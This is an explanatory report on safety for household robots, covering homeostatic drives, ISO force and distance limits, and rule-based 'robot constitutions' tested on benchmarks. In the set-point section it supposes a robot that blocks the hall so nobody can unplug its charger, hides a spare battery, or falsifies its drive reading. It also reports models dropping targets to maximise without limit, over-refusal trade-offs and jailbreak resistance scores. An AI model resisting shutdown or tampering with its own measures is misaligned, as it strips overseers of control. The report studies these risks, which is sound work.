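A robot can sense a quantity without looking after it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) trained simulated agents that each had to regulate an internal state. Helping emerged when a partner's state directly affected the agent's own, but not when the agent could merely observe it. The same should apply to the household robot. Its camera may detect that the person is in pain, but the robot has no reason to act on that information unless her pain raises its drive or lowers its reward in some other way.

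### What robots and simulated agents have learned

In 2006, Konidaris and Barto made an early attempt to train a simulated robot using drives, each ranging from 0 for complete dissatisfaction to 1 for complete satisfaction. Laurencon and colleagues describe the robot's reward as a weighted sum of its drives, with weights that changed over time to prioritise resources that were hard to reach. Every move also carried a constant penalty for each need that the robot was not satisfying. Laurencon and colleagues left the weights out of their own system and relied on the agent to learn which resources were hard to get.

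Social robots such as the one that Castro-González and colleagues built use a simpler scheme, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* summarises. Each drive $D_i$ has an activation level $L_d$. Below that level, the robot's motivation $M_i$ to act on the drive is zero. At or above it,

$$M_i = D_i + w_i$$

where $w_i$ depends on whether something that could satisfy the need is present. The robot then learns which actions keep its overall well-being high.

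The activation level stops the robot from acting on trivial shortfalls. Multiplying by the external cue meant that a distant charger could make even a flat battery seem unimportant. Adding the cue instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With the numbers from the previous section, tidying scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, while charging from the far end of the house with a flat battery scores 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the robot would still carry on with the dishes.

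*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* reports results from a real social robot called Mini. The researchers trained its decision-making in simulation and then ran it on the robot for 300 time steps. Mini had deficits corresponding to hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue, all starting at 50 out of 100. Its well-being rose from 50 to around 90 and stayed there, with occasional drops. Its well-being could not reach 100 because Mini could correct only one deficit at a time while the others grew.

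Mini's result is encouraging evidence that a policy trained in simulation can manage several drives on a robot. It is weaker evidence about survival, because a robot's hunger and thirst are numbers in software. The robot keeps working when its hunger count gets too high, but not when its battery runs out.

Some simulated agents have learned more of the behaviour themselves. Laurencon and colleagues placed an agent in a closed two-dimensional world with four hidden resources at fixed points. It could walk, run, turn, consume a resource or sleep. Moving made it tired, and as it grew more tired it lost the ability to run, then to walk. At the start, it didn't know where the resources were or how its actions would affect its body, so it had to learn to predict both.

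After training, the agent could find the resource it needed. It had learned to estimate, for each place and combination of needs, the total drive it would experience from then on. When it lacked one resource, the estimate was lower near the place where it could get that resource. Such an estimate could guide the household robot to its charger, much like the expected utility that Baldassarre and colleagues suggest. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept, and its world contained no chance events or other agents. In a follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) gave an agent two resources with set points of 1 and 2, and again found that it learned to regulate itself.

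In both of these experiments, the agent started with actions such as walking and sleeping already available. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) used low-level motor control instead, so the agent also had to learn how to move. It earned no separate reward for moving well, but it had to move to reach what it needed. They also compared several ways of turning a drive into a reward, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best. One likely reason is that this reward immediately reflects whether the last step helped. A penalty equal to the current drive is large throughout a long trip to the charger, even if every step is in the right direction.

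Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review also cites a 2024 study as evidence that the method can work on real systems. So far, though, the most ambitious learning has taken place in simulation, while real robots have learned narrower things, such as walking without overheating or choosing among ready-made skills. A household robot today could sensibly use learning to improve its route to the charger and the timing of its trips, while keeping the hand-written departure rule as a backup.

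Learning has a clear advantage over a simple threshold because it lets the robot act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared because the rats had learned to warm themselves when the cue came. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in simulated agents that could either warm themselves or do nothing. The agents learned to choose warming because it reduced the later drop in temperature.

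In the same way, the household robot could learn that a set table means a long evening of clearing up, and charge beforehand even though its battery is at 60%. It might also prepare when it didn't need to, as the rats did on the ninth day, when they received the cue but no alcohol and their temperature rose above normal. The robot would sometimes charge unnecessarily when the family was only having a simple meal, which would do little harm.

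### Learning a need without violating it

A reinforcement learner finds out that something is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin recognise that this is a problem for needs, because an animal that learned the danger of a body temperature above 45°C by reaching it would not recover. They argue that their agents avoid such extremes without having experienced them.

Their argument starts with an agent that knows nothing and moves its internal state up or down by one unit at random. The chance of $z$ steps in a row in the harmful direction is $2^{-z}$, so the agent will probably turn back before it gets far. When it returns to a state where it has already taken a harmful step, the earlier punishment makes it less likely to take that step again. Over time, it drifts towards the set point.

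In the simulations, the set point was 0 and the agents started at 30. One agent never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents given 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61.

The result is reassuring only if the point of no return is far enough away. If it had been at 60, at least one agent would have died. By the $2^{-z}$ formula, about 98 of the 100,000 agents would have taken ten harmful steps in a row at the start, before they had learned anything. That rate would be too high for household robots if ten steps were enough to hurt someone.

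The simulated agent also had two advantages over a real robot: it could always undo its last step, and its state didn't change unless it acted. A robot's battery drains even when the robot is idle, and the robot can regain the lost charge only at the charger. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes a further difficulty, which it calls vulnerability, in which a body becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse. For example, a robot that slows down to save power when its battery is low takes longer to reach the charger, so one early mistake makes the next more likely.

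For the battery, the designer can avoid this problem by training the policy in simulation, as Mini's designers did, although the simulation may leave out obstacles found in a real house, such as a pushchair in the hall. The designer can also set a false limit during training. If the robot receives the full penalty for running flat when its charge falls to 20%, it can make the mistake many times and still drive home.

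False limits can also help with contact forces. The robot could practise on a padded post and receive a penalty at a force well below the one that would hurt a hand. It would then start work near people with some idea of how hard it pushes. But people can move without warning, for example to reach for a kettle, so practice on a post can't cover everything the robot will encounter.

Another precaution is to record experiences of harm separately from other rewards. If a learner combines everything into one estimate, ten quick, successful trips past the stove can outweigh one on which it knocked a pan. With a separate record of harm, the near miss can keep the robot cautious however well the other trips went. The drawback is that the robot may avoid the stove long after someone has moved the pan, so it needs a safe way to discover that the danger has gone.

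With all these methods, the designer still has to build in the limit on force, and something other than the policy has to enforce it while the robot learns.

### Set points and maximisation

Some researchers value set points because they let an agent have enough, whether or not they help it survive. Roland Pihlakas, who designs benchmarks for AI safety, argues that an agent which maximises a quantity without limit always has a reason to get more of it, at the expense of everything else. An agent with several set points gains nothing from a surplus and can't make up for neglecting one need by more than meeting another. Once all its needs are met, it has no reason to take extreme measures.

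For example, a kitchen robot that gets one point for every dish it puts away can earn points all night by taking dishes out of the cupboard and putting them back. If instead its drive is the share of dishes out of place and its reward is how much that drive falls, it loses as much by taking a dish out as it gains by putting it back, so it has nothing left to do once every dish is put away.

In 2025, Pihlakas and colleagues published BioBlue, a set of benchmarks that test whether language models can behave in this bounded way. In long text-based simulations, the models had to keep a quantity near a target or balance several objectives. They often did well at first, but in some runs they later ignored the targets and increased one quantity without limit. After that, they usually did not recover.

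These results are a good reason not to rely on a set point that exists only as an instruction to a language model, and to test such models for longer than a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence about whether set points restrain an agent whose reward is built from them, because nobody had trained these models on such a reward. Newer models may also do better.

Agents that do learn from such rewards provide some evidence against Pihlakas's position. A set point limits how much of a quantity the agent seeks, but not the actions it will take to get it. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* trained an agent in Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, with no goal except to keep its internal quantities near their set points. The agent learned to find food and water, and also to attack enemies and build shelters. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors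 in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) found that simulated agents stocked up when resources were scarce.

All this is sensible in a survival game. In a house, the equivalent might be a robot that blocks the hall so nobody can unplug its charger, or hides a spare battery. The robot could do this even with a modest set point for charge, because it expects to need charge tomorrow and protecting the supply lowers its future drive. It might also find a way to lower its drive reading without changing the battery's charge.

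A bounded need can also lose its restraining effect when the designer combines it with an unbounded reward. Keramati and Gutkin use this to model overeating. They add a constant bonus $T$ for tasty food, regardless of hunger:

$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) + T$$

Here $K$ is the amount by which the food raises the internal state. If the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. Simulated agents given ordinary food settled at the original set point, and those given tasty food settled above it.

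The same could happen with a robot's mission. Suppose carrying a dish warms a motor by 0.05 and the user's mission gives a reward of 0.02 per dish. The formula gives a shift of 0.2, so a robot that judges each dish separately will keep working until its motor is about 0.2 hotter than the designer intended, even though the set point and drive function haven't changed. The designer could prevent this by making the robot stop at the temperature limit however many dishes are left.

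## Measuring physical harm to people

A household robot can't directly sense an injury to a person making tea, so its designers limit things it can measure that tend to go along with injury: how close the person is, how fast the robot's arm is moving, and how hard the arm would press on her if it hit her.

*Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually called ISO/TS 15066, covers the two main methods of protecting people from factory robots. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot keeps enough distance to stop before it can hit anyone. In *power and force limiting*, it may touch people, but only with limited force. The document also allows a robot to stand still while someone is in its workspace, or to move only while a person guides it by hand, but neither option would let a household robot do much work on its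 own around people.

### Keeping a distance

The smallest allowed gap is the *protective separation distance*. With the terms that *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists, it is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$ during the robot's reaction time $T_r$ and stopping time $T_s$. The robot keeps moving at speed $v_r$ while it reacts, then travels a further distance $S_s$ while it brakes. The intrusion distance $C$ allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

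Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards her at 0.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, and the three allowances add up to 0.2 m. In those 0.4 s she covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.05 m before it starts to brake and another 0.075 m while braking, when it averages half its initial speed. With the allowances, the total is 0.965 m, so the robot has to keep about 0.97 m away.

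The 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces the figure to ISO 13855, a standard on where to put safeguards around machines, and designers use it when the robot doesn't measure how fast the person is moving. Her walking accounts for two thirds of the distance in the example. If the arm moved at half the speed but took just as long to stop, the distance would shrink by only 6 cm. If it also stopped in half the time, the distance would fall to 0.64 m, so quick braking shortens the distance more than slow movement does.

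Published distances vary. The vision-based system needed about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the arm took 0.43 s to stop, and the person's movement alone accounted for 0.85 m. *Proximity Perception* gives only 0.236 m for a larger arm, but this leaves out the person's reach and the error in her position. Its inputs are also inconsistent. The arm is listed as travelling 5 cm while stopping from 5 m/s in 0.1 s, but steady braking would take 25 cm, which raises the total to about 0.44 m.

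A robot can also use the rule the other way round, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, and calculate how fast it may move at its present distance $S$. If it brakes steadily at a rate $a$ and $C$ now stands for all the allowances together, the limit is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

With the numbers above, the arm may move at 0.5 m/s when the person is 0.965 m away and at 0.21 m/s when she is 0.6 m away. At 0.36 m, it must be still.

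This limit also gives the robot a drive to keep her safe that rises before it touches her. At 0.6 m, with the arm moving at 0.5 m/s, the robot is 0.37 m closer than it should be. Unlike the battery's set point, the required distance changes from moment to moment and shrinks as the arm slows, so the robot can satisfy the need by slowing down or backing away.

In a small kitchen the person is usually less than a metre away, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would spend much of the afternoon waiting. If the robot measures her speed and counts it as zero while she stands at the counter, the required distance drops to 0.33 m. That is too short, because she can turn round and reach for a cup within the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop.

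A more careful method is to calculate every position that a person and the robot could reach in the next moment, and to stop the robot only if those positions could overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots using this method can keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, but only if they continuously measure the position of the person's body.

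### Limiting the force of a blow

Power and force limiting uses the force that a part of the body can take to calculate a speed limit for the robot. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) set out the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They treat the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness $k$.

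When the robot hits, the spring compresses and pushes the body part along until both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. The spring is now at its shortest and the force at its highest. The kinetic energy that the two masses have lost is in the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here $\mu$ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the two bodies into one number. Solving for $v$ gives the fastest speed at which the force stays within a limit $F$:

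$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm, which is 25,000 N/m, an effective mass of 40 kg and a force limit of 140 N, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reports. That force limit is for sustained contact. For a contact shorter than half a second, the limit is twice as high, 280 N, or about the weight of a 28 kg suitcase. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 40 × 10 / 50 = 8 kg, and

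$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{8 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.63\ \text{m/s}$$

In this model, a blow at that speed presses the chest in by 11 mm and reaches its peak force after 28 milliseconds. The household robot takes 100 milliseconds to react. A force sensor can therefore stop the arm from continuing to press, but it can't soften the first blow, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact. The same delay makes force a poor basis for a drive, because a need that becomes active only when measured force passes a limit, like the avoidance need described earlier, can affect the robot's behavior only after the blow has landed.

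The calculation also assumes that she can move. If the arm pins her against the worktop, her body can't give way, so the calculation has to use the robot's full 10 kg. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating this case separately, with the force limit for sustained contact. That gives a speed limit of 140/√(10 × 25,000), or 0.28 m/s, less than half the speed allowed in open space. Kitchens have many worktops, and clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. For this robot, 0.28 m/s is therefore the better starting point unless it can reliably tell when there is nothing behind her.

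ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg casserole counts as 10 kg. The true figure depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues warn that the estimate is often too cautious but can be too lenient in some postures.

A robot on wheels makes this worse. Suppose the household robot weighs 60 kg and drives across the kitchen with its arm held stiffly in front. Nearly all of its weight is behind the arm, so the reduced mass rises to 24 kg and the speed limit for the chest falls to 0.36 m/s. Its normal driving speed of 0.5 m/s exceeds that limit, so it should fold its arm before it sets off.

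Measured collisions agree only roughly with the formula. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), researchers hit a measuring device with two commercial arms, with and without soft coverings. At one position, the formula gave a speed limit of 0.26 m/s, while the limits found by measuring force ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s depending on the set-up. At another, the formula gave 0.16 m/s, but every measured limit was at least 0.25 m/s. Designers should therefore use the formula for a first estimate and measure the finished robot's collision forces.

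### Where the limits come from

Researchers set limits like these by pressing on volunteers until it starts to hurt. A team at the University of Mainz pressed slowly at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. Their results cover only sustained pressure. For short blows, the standard at least doubles the limits for sustained contact, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) report that the limits came from estimates in earlier literature, and call them preliminary. They therefore ran their own study with 112 volunteers, covering 28 places on the body.

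To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a small metal or foam pad into the volunteer at 1 mm per second. The volunteer held a switch and pressed it fully when the pressure became slightly painful, which made the pad spring back. To imitate a blow, the researchers let a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg swing into the volunteer, a little faster each time, until it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense up beforehand. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some people less well than others.

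Pain is a cautious stand-in for injury. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and such data are of little use for finding the threshold for bruising. Behrens and colleagues confirmed on arms and legs that pain takes much less force to cause than injury, before they tested more delicate parts of the body.

People can still feel pain when a robot stays within the limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* describes the usual limit as the third quartile of the measured thresholds, the force at which three quarters of the volunteers have already reported pain. In the same study, pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but the most pain that subjects would bear came at levels above them. Very few of the subjects who reached that maximum had even minor bruises.

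The evidence is fairly reassuring about injury to healthy adults, but the exact numbers are uncertain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people with blows to two places on the body. Its results and those of earlier studies differed considerably because each study used different contact conditions. The 280 N figure is therefore too uncertain for a designer to treat as a precise boundary.

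### Which standards apply to a kitchen robot

ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits for industrial robots, not for robots in a kitchen, although ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO last confirmed it in 2022 and, as of June 2026, still listed it as current but due for revision. Work on the first part of a successor began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. That part will cover thresholds and data for physical contact.

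ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition divides robots into two classes and adds a maximum-force test for one of them. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished application, including the tools and the space around the robot. It includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

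Zanella and colleagues explain that Part 2 also no longer treats a robot itself as collaborative, only an application. This is sensible, since an arm that is safe holding a sponge may not be safe holding a bread knife. However, Part 2 excludes consumer products for household use, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform, and all three exclusions apply to the household robot.

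The closest-fitting standard is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics: Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots for personal and commercial use and deals with physical contact between robots and people. The final draft was in its approval phase in June 2026, so it may have replaced the 2014 edition since.

ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), which sets out how to measure contact forces, is for professional robots in industry and services, though ISO says it can also be useful for consumer robots. An early draft of another standard, ISO 25874, gives a good reason for this distinction. According to *Robotics*, the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) entry for the draft, an industrial site is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. The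 maker of a household robot can use the 280 N figure, but then has to show that it is suitable for people such as toddlers and grandmothers.

### Sharp and hot things in the gripper

Force alone is a poor measure of the harm a knife can do. Suppose the robot presses on someone's hand with 10 N, which is about the weight of a litre of milk and far below any limit for blunt contact. Spread over a padded surface of 10 cm², the force produces a pressure of 1 N per square centimetre, which the person barely notices. Applied through a knife point with an area of one square millimetre, the same force produces 1,000 N per square centimetre, about the pressure that Zanella and colleagues associate with a needle.

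Designers of factory robots deal with this by keeping sharp shapes off the robot and limiting pressure as well as force. Zanella and colleagues add that the allowed speed is proportional to the contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² would double the speed. That makes sense when pressure is the tighter limit. But Behrens and colleagues describe the force limits as already meant for blunt surfaces, so extra padding doesn't obviously justify exceeding them. It is safer to calculate the speed each limit allows and use the lower one.

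A household robot picks up different objects, so the area that would touch a person in a collision can shrink from one minute to the next, even though the arm stays the same. The robot would have to recognise a knife, for example, and either keep further away from people or leave the knife where it is.

Burns don't depend on force. A pan straight from the oven burns at the lightest touch, and hot soup can reach someone the arm never touches. Distance is a better proxy for harm than force here, but the margin has to cover spills as well as collisions. Although ISO 10218-2 excludes loads that could be dangerous in themselves, such as molten metals and acids, a measure of harm for a kitchen robot has to account for hot soup.

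### Children, frail people and heads

The force formula can allow a robot to hit a child at a higher speed than an adult. Suppose a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40, and the other inputs stay the same. The reduced mass falls to 5 kg, and the allowed speed rises from 0.63 to 0.79 m/s. This happens because a lighter body gives way more easily, so at a given speed the spring compresses less and the peak force is lower. The designer can offset this by lowering the force limit for children, but the Mainz data come from healthy adults and don't show how much to lower it.

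A person who gives way when a robot pushes them can fall. At the moment of greatest compression, the adult is moving backwards at 0.13 m/s and the child at 0.40 m/s. Someone who walks with a frame might lose her balance from a painless push and then hit the floor much harder than the robot hit her. Pain tests couldn't have shown this, because Behrens and colleagues held each body part still with straps and cushions so that their volunteers felt the blow but couldn't fall.

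An arm at the height of an adult's chest may also hit a child's face, which tolerates much less. In tests on the head, Behrens and colleagues raised the pendulum's speed by only 0.01 m/s at a time, compared with 0.05 m/s elsewhere. They didn't test the muscle at the side of the neck because their doctors thought a blow there might damage nearby nerves, with unpredictable results. Their list of 29 places doesn't include the eye, so the study gives designers no pain limit for a fork at eye level. Designers should therefore keep the arm out of that space when someone is near.

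### People the robot fails to detect

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the robot detects the person. If it doesn't, the gap in the calculation is effectively infinite and the arm may move at full speed. If full speed is 1.5 m/s, the blow would reach about 670 N with the chest values above, well over twice the limit.

Designers have a reason to accept some of this risk, because a robot without a detector must always move slowly enough to be safe in the worst collision possible in its workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. The time saved depends on the networks being right when they detect nobody.

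Briefly failing to detect someone is less serious, but it uses up the margin quickly. If the robot checks its camera ten times a second, each frame in which it misses the person adds 0.1 s to its reaction time. At the speeds in the first example, the gap between the person and the arm shrinks by another 0.21 m in that time, slightly more than all the allowances combined.

A low error rate per frame can be misleading because misses tend to have a cause that lasts. If every miss were independent, a detector that misses a person in one frame out of a thousand would miss five in a row about once in three million years of continuous use. But when a person crouches behind the open door of the dishwasher, the camera may miss her in every frame until she stands up. A useful test would measure how often and for how long the robot loses track of people who are kneeling, reaching into cupboards or sitting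 on the floor.

The robot can also keep track of areas it can't see. If the dishwasher door hides part of the floor, the robot can treat that area as occupied and slow down nearby. Where it can't rule out a person, it should stay within the contact speed of 0.28 m/s, because that limit doesn't depend on the camera detecting them.

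## Harm that depends on the situation

A household robot can stay within every contact limit and still do serious harm. It could hand a toddler a bread knife, slowly and with hardly any force. It could set a hot pan on a plastic tablecloth, or put the bleach away next to the soft drinks. People will want the robot to make the same movements in other situations, such as passing a knife to an adult or setting a pan on a trivet, so its designer can't prevent these harms by limiting force or distance.

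*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for common-sense constraints of this kind, which are too numerous to list. Its examples include keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Designers now try to build in such needs by writing rules and giving them to the AI model that plans the robot's actions.

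### From a rule to a changed plan

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics systems, a planning model works out the steps of a task from the user's request and camera images. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. A written rule mainly affects the planning model, which can drop or change a step before the arm moves.

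A *robot constitution* is a list of such rules that the designer puts at the start of the planning model's prompt. Google DeepMind used an early one in *AutoRT* (2024), a system in which language models proposed tasks for more than 20 robots in several buildings. The robots collected 77,000 episodes, some under human control. Since a model proposed the tasks and few people were supervising, the model also had to check its own proposals against the constitution, which covered safety and the robot's physical limits. People wrote the constitution by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues think this limited how many rare dangers it could cover.

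In their version of the check, the model receives the constitution, an image, a description of the situation and one instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro classed this as a violation, citing the fire hazard and the relevant rule, and proposed turning off the stove first.

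Suppose the household robot's constitution forbids putting hot things on anything that melts, and the robot plans to move a pan from the hob to the table. To apply the rule, the model has to infer that the pan is hot because it was on a lit hob, that the shiny cloth on the table is plastic, and that plastic melts. If it gets all this right, it rejects the step and looks for a trivet. If it mistakes the cloth for a painted tabletop, it allows the step, even though the rule is clear.

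The robot also has to check the fix, since the new plan might be to put the pan on the floor, within the toddler's reach. It has to repeat the check as it works, because a plan to carry a knife to the sink may be harmless when the robot makes it but dangerous ten seconds later, when the toddler runs in.

A robot that refused every instruction would pass a test that only measured refusals, so a useful test also measures how many tasks the robot completes. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) measured both for RuleGraph, a planner that checks its plans against rules. On a benchmark of 70 instructions, RuleGraph let no attacks through and had a task success rate of 100%. A simpler method, in which a model judged a single plan, let two attacks through and had a success rate of 86%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 of a separate set of safe instructions,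 but with such a small sample, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 7%.

### Generating the rules

Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover more dangers than people would think to write down, so they started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. One model proposed a change to make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad outcomes, and rules to prevent the bad ones.

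The researchers assembled these rules into constitutions and had models amend the rules, which tended to make them more general. For one constitution, the amendments raised agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than handwritten constitutions and models with no constitution.

These scores come from the ASIMOV benchmark, named after Isaac Asimov, the author who ranked three laws for fictional robots. It draws on the altered pictures, hospital injury reports, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. Nearly all of its almost 3 million instructions are for training. The test portion has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 items.

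An error rate of 15.7% would be unworkable in a kitchen. Suppose the household robot plans 500 harmless steps and one dangerous step a day, and the check misjudges both kinds at that rate. It would refuse about 79 harmless steps a day and let a dangerous one through roughly once a week. The real error rate on everyday steps is probably much lower, since the benchmark concentrates on awkward cases. Some of the 15.7% may also be disagreement about manners, because the labels record whether people found an instruction undesirable, which is partly a matter of taste.

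The designer also has to decide how detailed the constitution should be. A very short one, such as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, depends heavily on the underlying model already behaving well. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive constitution worked better when the model was hostile or compromised.

### How well models recognise physical danger

A rule about danger only helps if the model detects the danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using a successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Five people rated each item, and the researchers discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much.

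The text part has 319 scenarios, which a model wrote from US emergency department reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at predicting the effects of a proposed action, which matter more when a robot is deciding what to do. The top models scored 74% on whether an action would reduce or increase the risk, and 66% on how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

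Recognising danger from video was even harder. On 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. The models also had to identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the clips. This measure treats early and late answers the same, although a robot that acts too late can't prevent the injury.

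A third part, with 164 images, comes closest to testing whether a model follows a designer's written limits. The model receives a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and has to point to the objects the robot may handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, with the most errors on what a given gripper can hold. These rates would be lower in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers designed the images to be difficult and included at least one forbidden object in each. The results still suggest that a written payload limit is a poor substitute for a load sensor in the wrist.

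Jindal and colleagues found that models did better with more time to reason before answering. Training them on examples of such reasoning helped further, and the resulting models beat all the leading general models on these tasks. But smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, and a robot that has to watch for danger continuously may need a small, fast model.

### Safety results for the newest robot models

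In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind adopted this approach in its own planning model, training it to reason about safety before acting. The next version followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Parada also reports that the planning model got better at detecting people nearby and bringing the robot to a safe stop.

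Her announcement gives no scores for any of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the planning model, mentions significant gains in following safety instructions, also without figures. It also forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A kitchen with a toddler and a pan of hot soup seems to fit that description. The restriction may be standard legal caution, but it means the company isn't offering the model as a safeguard for the toddler.

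The new version of Gemini Robotics, 2.5, checks its reasoning for hazards while it acts, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates. If the 43% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 65% to 93%.

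The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the general model overseeing the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of such attempts, compared with 82% for the July planning model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for a set of 1,500 prompts. At 98.8%, about 18 of those prompts would still get through. The two reports may describe different tests, because Google DeepMind did not say the 99.5% was a score on the new benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, but nobody outside the company has checked them.

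*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Even after a perfect score, a family wouldn't know whether their robot, with its particular gripper, may handle knives in a home with a two-year-old. Lindahl (2025) describes another study that tested models in scenes such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home, and every model failed. The researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

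### Why chatbot alignment may not carry over

Alexander Robey, George Pappas and other researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford published a more general argument in *Science Robotics* in 2026. As Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises it, developers have taught chatbots to refuse requests that are harmful in almost any context, such as instructions for building a bomb. A robot often receives a reasonable request that becomes dangerous because of what is in the room. For example, it can safely pour hot water into a mug unless someone's hand is in the way. A robot that always refused to pour would be useless, so it has to check where the hand is.

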